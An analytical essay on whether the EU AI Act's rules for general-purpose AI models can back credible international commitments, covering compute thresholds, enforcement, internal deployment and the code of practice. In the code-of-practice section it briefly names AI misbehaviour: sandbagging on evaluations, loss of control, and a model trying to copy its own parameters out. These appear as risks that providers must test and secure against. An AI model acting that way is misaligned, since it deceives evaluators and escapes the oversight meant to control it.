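# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as a basis for international AI commitments

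## The argument and the terms it uses

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 European Union law that sets rules for AI on the EU market. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The EU opted for binding rules when most other regulators were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies in every member state without national legislation. As Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a regulation also binds private companies on the EU market directly, whereas most international instruments address only governments.

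Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must produce some documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models, a stricter tier for models with exceptional capabilities or reach, must also assess and reduce the dangers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament.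 For Chapter V, however, Article 88 (in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Commission exclusive powers of supervision and enforcement and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Those powers started on 2 August 2026. A developer in San Francisco therefore answers to one regulator for its model across 27 countries, and a foreign government can ask one office how the EU applies these rules.

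### Four steps from a law to a promise

Governments have talked about joint rules for the most capable models since at least 2023, but very little of what they have agreed is law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the international instruments, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G7's code for developers and the declarations of four AI summits, and finds only one that is legally binding. The rest are soft law, such as principles, voluntary codes and dialogues. When a government pledges to make developers test their models, other governments have to guess whether it will do so.

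The AI Act suggests that governments could remove some of the guesswork in international AI commitments by promising abroad what their laws already require at home.

1. The EU already has a rule.
2. It enforces the rule.
3. A promise to keep the rule is therefore cheap for the EU to make, and other governments can believe it.
4. Those governments gain something from the promise.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related but more ambitious argument, which also starts with domestic regulation. Countries would first regulate large training runs themselves, through risk assessments, prior approval, audits of data centres and independent evaluation during training. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civil nuclear plants, would then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A chip agreement could support this system by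 allowing only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards to import state-of-the-art chips. The four steps above claim much less, since they need no new agency or export controls and concern one existing law in one jurisdiction. They are also easier to check, because each can fail in its own way.

| Step | How it could fail | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The EU has a rule | The duties miss the models or dangers that other governments worry about, or are so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has met them | "Which models and duties the Act covers"; "How the code of practice makes the duties checkable" |
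| 2. It enforces the rule | The Commission holds strong powers and leaves them unused | "What the AI Office can do and has done" |
| 3. The promise is cheap and believable | The EU rewrites the rule, the person who makes the promise has no authority to make it, or the promise reaches further than the law | "How delay and simplification affect the rules"; "Who can commit the EU, and by what procedure"; "Which international promises existing EU law could back" |
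| 4. Others gain from it | Other governments get the benefit without the promise, or dislike the rule | "Whether other governments would agree" |

The argument depends mostly on step three, which claims that the promise takes the EU little extra work and that it is believable. It takes little extra work because the legislature has already voted, the AI Office has hired staff, and companies have set up their compliance work. It is believable partly because outsiders can watch the regulator, and partly because breaking it would be slower and more public than a minister changing her mind. To drop a duty in the Act, the Commission has to propose an amending law, and the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) have to pass it. This is still possible, and the EU did amend the Act in 2026.

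Steps three and four are in tension. The promise requires little of the EU because the EU would do what it promises anyway, but for the same reason other governments would get most of the benefit without the promise. Suppose a developer tests its model for help with biological weapons because EU law requires it, and fixes what it finds before releasing the same model worldwide. People in Brazil are safer whether or not the EU has promised Brazil anything. The promise mainly adds insurance, because the EU gives up some of its freedom to repeal the rule later. That may be worth a good deal to a government that plans its own policy around the rule, but it is also a real burden on the EU, and the burden grows with the value of the insurance. "Cheap" in step three should therefore mean that the promise requires little of the EU today but could constrain it later.

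### Three legal forms

"Promise" has so far covered documents of very different weight. A binding agreement is a treaty, which creates obligations under international law for the parties that have consented to it. The one real example in AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The EU signed the convention in September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention binds nobody yet because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in the Dutch Treaty Database's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* the EU's is the only one among 21 signatories. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed the convention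 but not ratified it. A party that signs subject to ratification signals an intention but does not consent to be bound until it ratifies.

A political commitment is a declaration or pledge that creates no obligation under international law. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI is a typical example. All 38 OECD members and eight other countries adhere to it, and Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a political commitment to make best efforts. A government that makes no effort risks only embarrassment. The call for control of frontier models that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and other leaders endorsed in September 2026 is also a political commitment. The Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that it is not a binding regulation. Political commitments are still useful because governments can agree on them quickly,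 and countries that would never ratify a treaty sometimes join them.

Technical arrangements are made at a lower level of government. In these, authorities set out how they will work together, normally without creating legal obligations for their states. The EU has had one with Singapore since 20 November 2024, signed by two civil servants, a director-general of the Commission and the permanent secretary of a Singaporean ministry. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists its contents as exchange of information and good practice, joint testing of general-purpose models, shared tools and benchmarks, and work on standards and research. The name of such a document can suggest more activity than takes place under it. The later *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* of the EU–Singapore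 Digital Partnership Council uses cautious wording for an arrangement already signed. In it, the two sides reaffirmed their willingness to implement the arrangement and said that they intended "to continue exploring exchanges" on evaluating language models.

### Three kinds of offer

Legal form determines how firmly a government commits itself, but what it commits to do matters more for the four-step argument. Suppose, for example, that a country requires every new type of car to pass a brake test, and has an inspectorate that runs the tests and fines manufacturers who cheat.

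The country could promise its neighbours that it will keep the brake test. The promise adds no burden now, and the neighbours can see the inspectorate at work.

The country could also offer to cooperate on testing. Its inspectors could tell the neighbours' inspectors when a car fails, or it could accept a certificate from a neighbour's test track, so that a manufacturer tests once and sells in both countries. Neither requires a new standard for brakes, but the country needs to trust the other inspectorate, and it may need legal authority to share a manufacturer's confidential data or honour a foreign certificate.

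Or it could promise that from 2030 every new car will stop automatically for pedestrians, which no law yet requires. Keeping that promise depends on a vote that parliament has not yet held, and the brake inspectorate's excellent record is only weak evidence of how parliament will vote.

All three kinds of offer occur in AI. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention is close to a pure case of promising to keep a rule already in force. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union approved the convention on the ground that its substance coincides "to a large extent" with the AI Act, and specified that the EU will implement it "exclusively through" the Act and other relevant EU law. Such a promise covers only what the law behind it covers. The Act excludes AI systems that serve only national security purposes, for instance, and in the same decision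 the Council instructed the Commission to take no position on national security uses in the convention's meetings. A foreign government that worries mostly about military AI would get nothing from such a promise.

The Singapore arrangement is an offer to share information. So is the partnership that the UK and Canada renewed in October 2026. The two governments will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Recognition of another country's checks goes further than either. If the AI Office accepted a British evaluation in place of one that EU law requires, the British result would have legal effects in the EU, which would need some basis in the Act.

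The chip agreement described earlier, for example, would impose new duties that need new law. A country that joined would have to bar exports to anyone outside the safeguards, and the AI Act, which covers placing models on the EU market, does not provide for that.

The four-step argument supports these offers to different degrees. It directly supports a promise to keep an existing rule. It gives some support to an offer of information, because a regulator that can compel companies to hand over documents has more to share than an institute that can only request them, although confidentiality may stop the regulator from sharing what it holds. It gives almost no support to a promise of new duties, because the first step is missing. International proposals tend to combine the three, so a reader has to separate them before judging whether the EU can keep a given pledge.

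### The opposing thought

A detailed domestic law may well make international agreement harder. A negotiator whose legislature has already acted cannot change the law during the talks. If the other side wants a different threshold or a longer deadline for reports, the EU has to refuse or amend the Act, and an amendment lets other interest groups reopen the clauses they care about. A government without a statute can simply agree. A fixed law can also strengthen a negotiator's position, since "our law does not let us go lower" is persuasive when everyone knows it is true, but only with a partner who wants the deal badly enough to accept the EU's standard, and many will not. When the EU and the UK announced plans in late 2026 for a digital partnership that could cover AI safety, their joint statement included the phrase "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", as ITPro reported in *UK-EU ‘digital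 partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. The phrase is standard diplomatic language and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that both sides want to cooperate without changing their own rules.

Another objection is that domestic law may not matter much, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. Two examples give this some support. The EU and Singapore signed their arrangement about nine months before the duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025, a date given in the European Commission's note on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so cooperation between authorities evidently did not require an enforceable rule. The Council of Europe convention also shows that one party's law does not lead the others to ratify, since the EU relied on the Act to ratify and is still the only party to have done so. This second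 example is weaker evidence than it appears, because ratification is slow everywhere, the EU's own took 20 months from signature, and the other signatories have domestic reasons for delay that are unrelated to the EU.

Neither doubt refutes the argument, which is that a working domestic law makes some promises easier to give and to believe, not that domestic law produces treaties. That could be true of a few useful promises even if most international agreements on AI come about in some other way. It could also be true only of promises that nobody abroad particularly wants.

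## Which models and duties the Act covers

Chapter V has two tests, applied in order: whether a model is general-purpose, and whether it poses systemic risk. The systemic-risk tier matters most to foreign governments, but a model that is not general-purpose cannot fall into it, however much harm it could do.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

Under the definition in Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", but the article sets no numerical threshold. Recital 98 gives a partial one. A model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by having it predict the next word of a text. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties.

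The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a firmer criterion, which has two parts according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a note from a society of technology lawyers. Training must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The Commission's working paper had used a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two documents.

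The criterion is only indicative. A model that can do little beyond playing chess, forecasting the weather or generating song lyrics does not count as general-purpose, however much computation it took. A small version of a large model still counts if the large one met the criterion (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and they state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

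### Is it a systemic-risk model?

Under Article 51, a model falls into the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because "most advanced" can't be measured directly, the Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

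A provider can estimate that total before training starts. The usual approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The six comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

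6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. On the same data, a model crosses the line at about 111 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model comes to 7.2 × 10^23, enough for the general-purpose criterion and far too little for the presumption. In some designs each token passes through only part of the network, and then only the active part counts. A model with 600 billion parameters of which 40 billion are active would come to 3.6 × 10^24 on the same data and escape the presumption, despite being larger than the first model on paper.

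Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters most in practice, because a company that has reserved the chips for a training run already knows roughly how much computation the run will use. According to Orrick, the guidelines are explicit that notification may be due before training is complete. The European Commission likewise expects providers to notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before the public does. This early information is one of the more valuable things the EU can offer a partner, if confidentiality rules allow the Office to share it.

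A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model, despite the computation used to train it, lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk. A provider might argue this if a large training run produced a mediocre model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified it about. A provider can later ask for a reassessment, but under Article 52 it must give new reasons and wait at least six months after the designation. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

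To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach in the EU market. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model trained with relatively little compute could therefore enter the tier.

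### What the count handles badly

Counting operations made sense when developers improved models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. Much of the recent improvement comes from other sources. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that advances in reinforcement learning and computational efficiency challenged the method before anyone had properly put it into practice.

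In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This computation counts in law because Recital 111 includes everything a provider does before deployment to enhance the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But the simple formula understates it, because the model may write out thousands of attempts that contribute little or nothing to the final correction. More importantly, the threshold gives every operation the same weight, even though one used for reinforcement learning may add much more skill at mathematics or hacking than one used to read another web page.

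Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is a harder case. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and a 30-billion-parameter student is trained on them. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 4 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the threshold, though the student may have gained much of the teacher's ability. Including the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher would put the student well over the threshold, but Recital 111 does not mention that compute.

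Computation at inference time, when the finished model answers a question, does not count toward the threshold. A developer can let a model reason for an hour instead of a second, or run a hundred copies and keep the best answer, without adding to the total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

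These are measurement problems, and designation can correct them one model at a time. Hacker and colleagues also raise an objection that better measurement would not resolve. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, but manipulation, discrimination and false information at scale can come from much weaker ones. Failures can also spread because many institutions rely on similar models. For a foreign partner worried about help with biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous models, a test based on how advanced a model is makes a reasonable start, but this tier would do little for a government worried about biased lending decisions across its banking sector.

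The Commission can change the thresholds without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend them and add benchmarks by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. This flexibility is awkward for an international pledge, because one that names 10^25 FLOP could be out of date after a single delegated act. A pledge about "systemic-risk models as EU law defines them" would stay current, but the partner would have to accept a category that the Commission can change.

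### A biology model outside both tests

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, a limit it cannot get around so easily. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence with ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

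Qureshi and colleagues took a standard chain of seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building, and weaponisation. This is weak evidence of actual danger, because they based their ratings on the model's documentation and measured nothing in a laboratory. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

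Their legal analysis is more convincing. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, all within protein science, and the Act does not settle whether generality inside one field is enough. Recital 98 suggests that it is, since even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters. The guidelines weigh strongly against this reading because they require a model to generate language, on the grounds that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. They also list models of physical systems among their examples of models the law does not cover. The result is odd, because Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. The legislature evidently had biology in mind, yet a model that works only with such sequences will probably never be assessed under that annex.

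Qureshi and colleagues overstate the computation used to train the 1.4-billion-parameter version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 10^23 criterion, but with the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21, well below the criterion. Their figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which one pass through the same data already takes 4.5 × 10^23. The small version, which anyone can download, would then fail the computation criterion as well as the language one. Dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, as they suggest, might therefore cover the large version, which has the safety filters, but not the open one, unless the developer derived the small model from the large one or the Commission set the computation criterion aside.

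The other remedies discussed are for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 directly, for the legislature to let a model be classed as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, and for the EU to add biological models to its export controls. The Commission could do the first alone. Until it does, the EU has no working rule to support a promise to control biological design tools, so a partner should treat such a promise as a promise to create new duties.

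### What providers have to do

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a legal guide for education companies, lists four duties for general-purpose models under Article 53. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 55 adds duties for models in the stricter tier.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
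|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks and misuse | No | No | Yes |
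| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Record and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and the provider publishes the parameters and information about the architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes. This limit matters internationally because it keeps the most capable open models from being exempt, and models that anyone can download cross borders more easily than any others.

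Providers have to publish only the summary of training content. The Commission issued a template for it on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. Providers send test results, risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office, or keep them until the office asks for them. A foreign government therefore learns little about the models its country imports unless the EU shares more.

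Article 55 also does not require a licence. The provider evaluates its own model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may release the model without the AI Office's approval. The proposal for an international agency in the previous section would require prior approval of large training runs, which Chapter V does not require. Article 55 states its duties briefly, and the code of practice adds the details, including the deadlines for incident reports.

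A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's computation, and the new provider's duties then cover only the modification. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model above, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few modifications are that large. Someone who downloads an open systemic-risk model and removes its safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning would normally stay far below the threshold, so what the original provider did to anticipate this matters more in practice.

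### Armies, foreign developers and laboratories

The Act's national security exclusion, in Article 2(3), also covers military and defence uses, but only where a system serves those purposes exclusively. A company that sells one model to hospitals and to an army still owes the Chapter V duties for that model. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so it is unclear whether it covers a general-purpose model supplied only to a defence ministry. In practice, a partner should assume that the AI Office will have no information about such a model.

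Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) emphasises. The guidelines interpret placing a model on the market broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists their examples, which include access through a programming interface or cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, and a download from a public repository. A laboratory with no office, staff or paying customers in Europe can therefore become a provider by uploading its model to a site that Europeans use.

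Chapter V does not cover a developer outside the EU that serves only its home market. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as also covering general-purpose models whose outputs people use in the EU, but the wording gives this reading little support. Article 2(1)(c) refers to the output of an AI system, and only Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models. A foreign government that fears a particular developer in a third country should first ask whether that developer sells or gives away its model in the EU. If it does not, Chapter V gives the EU no power over the developer, and a promise based on the chapter cannot create that power.

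The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Neither exclusion prevents the Act from applying once the developer releases the result as a product.

### Models that stay inside the developer

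Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Internal use is a safety concern of its own, particularly when a company uses its model to build the next one with little human oversight.

If the company intends to release the model in the EU, the duties begin before the release. Notification can be due during training, and under the code of practice, providers should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The difficult case is a model that the company has not released and may never release.

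On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a general-purpose model that its provider has not placed on the market. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. It also applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, but the article does not extend that term to models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, likewise concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

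Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagrees, although he calls the question open. He argues, among other things, that using a model in one's own business is a commercial activity and therefore counts as placing it on the market. He borrows this from the EU's deforestation regulation, which counts use in the trader's own business as commercial activity, and he admits that it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

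His better argument rests on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes own use. So a company that builds its unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives the assistant to its staff in the EU would have placed the model on the market. The argument depends on the line between a model and a system, which the Act leaves vague. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in research papers and official documents and proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. If a court adopted something similar, nearly all internal use would involve a system, since employees cannot do much with parameters alone.

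In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Recital 97 then exempts a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The guidelines correspondingly list using a model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service as an example of placing it on the market. But the recital also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That sentence is the best support for covering internal frontier models, though a recital cannot extend the articles on its own.

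The scientific research exclusion might still exempt a company that uses its model only for AI research. Pistillo thinks the exclusion is narrow. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and he borrows the distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions at laboratory scale, while product research aims to improve a product or its production. By that standard, the exclusion would cover a deliberately misaligned model built to study how it fails, but not a model that speeds up the training of the company's next commercial model. The analogy has problems, some of which he raises himself. Particle physics is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research.

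Even if Pistillo is right on all of this, his argument has a geographical limit, because own use has to be "in the Union". If a developer in California restricted an internal model to its American staff, the Recital 97 argument would not apply. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the system's outputs, such as its research results, but a company can avoid that too, and the developer with most to hide would find these steps the easiest to take.

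The standard reference work does not resolve this doubt. Pistillo wrote his paper for the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, a scholarly guide to these provisions, but circulated it before review, so it represents his own view. When the commentary opened in April 2026, its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The commentary started with Chapter V, but most of this dispute depends on Article 2. Clifford Chance finds the guidelines useful but insufficient on what "placing on the market" means, and expects companies to decide case by case.

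The EU can therefore promise with some confidence that developers will assess the most capable models before they reach the European market, but it cannot safely promise the same for a model that a company keeps for internal use outside Europe. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, so a partner with many frontier laboratories in its territory may be able to promise more on this point than the EU can.

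## How the code of practice makes the duties checkable

If the EU promised other governments only the duties in Article 55, those governments would struggle to tell whether a company had complied. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a report after three weeks might or might not count as undue delay. They must also evaluate their models, which could mean a weekend of testing by their own staff or months of work with outside experts.

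The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. The guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the code turns the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The code largely does this for documents, tests and deadlines, but much less for how much risk is acceptable.

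### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The work took nine months and several rounds of drafts and comments, according to the chairs' statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The code was due in May 2025, as Andrews reported for the IAPP, and came out three weeks before the duties began to apply.

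The drafters shortened the code late in the process. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) released in March, had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final version has 10. The third draft had already left out key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of whether a company has kept a commitment, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. As a result, the AI Office has no target for the amount of outside testing and must judge it from what providers report.

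The list of named risks seems to have been stable by the third draft. An early template for company safety frameworks by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, apparently follows that draft and already contains the four risks in the final text. It also has a heading for independent external assessors.

### From framework to model report

Suppose a provider realises during training that its model will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It notifies the Commission on 1 October 2026 and plans to release the model on 15 February 2027.

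The provider first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It has to adopt the framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 29 October, and in any case at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes the provider's risk levels, the safeguards it would need at each level, and when it expects a model to exceed the highest level its models have reached so far. It also has to state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed. The provider reviews the framework at least once a year after release, and earlier if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

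Next, the provider identifies the risks. It must always include four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
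- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks, and the chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination and concentration of power. A risk outside the four counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider can often set discrimination aside. Foreign findings can inform this stage because the provider must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives that the office endorses for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative.

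For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", but the testing standards are stricter. Results must be reproducible, and testers must match the skills and tools of the people who might misuse the model, because a model that refuses a plain request may comply after some fine-tuning. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

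The provider compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A scale for biology might run from "explains textbook virology" to "guides a novice through growing a pathogen". The provider adds a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

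Providers can largely choose their own safeguards. They can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor inputs and outputs, or give access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to break them and suit the way the model is released. For example, a filter on the provider's server doesn't protect a model that anyone can download and run elsewhere.

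The provider must also secure the model against theft, and the chapter sets a concrete minimum. The measures must protect against an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They must also cover insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own parameters elsewhere. The chapter lets the provider decide whether to plan for foreign intelligence services as "other expected threat actors", so a partner whose main fear is theft by a state cannot assume that the code covers it. A model less capable than one already free to download is exempt.

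The provider must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day it releases a model. In the report, the provider justifies its decision to proceed, gives all the relevant test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It may redact only what national security laws require, an exception that could matter for American developers. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late (8 March in the example). The office then has only an interim report at release, which includes the justification but not the test results.

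For everyone else, the provider publishes summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs urge the AI Office to use what it learns from providers to engage "much more actively in international fora", while respecting trade secrets.

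The provider also has to decide who inside the company is responsible for these duties. For instance, one executive has to monitor risk without also running research or product development. The wording has needed further explanation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) offers a legal analysis and a checklist for this part of the code alone. A foreign official who wants to know what a provider must do may therefore need to read the guidance as well as the code.

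### Outside evaluators

Because providers have an interest in the results of their own tests, the chapter also requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management. They must also have relevant expertise and keep what they learn properly secure. The definition does not exclude public bodies, so a foreign government's testing institute could probably qualify.

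There are two exceptions. One applies if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already completed the full process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. This exception should rarely help a company with a new frontier model, since the company aims to outperform earlier models.

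The other applies if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, and it is harder to police. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search, and suggests at least another 20 business days for most evaluations. For a release on 15 February, a provider would have to start searching by about 21 December, or earlier to allow for holidays. A provider that skips the outside tests because its search failed must explain the failure in its model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

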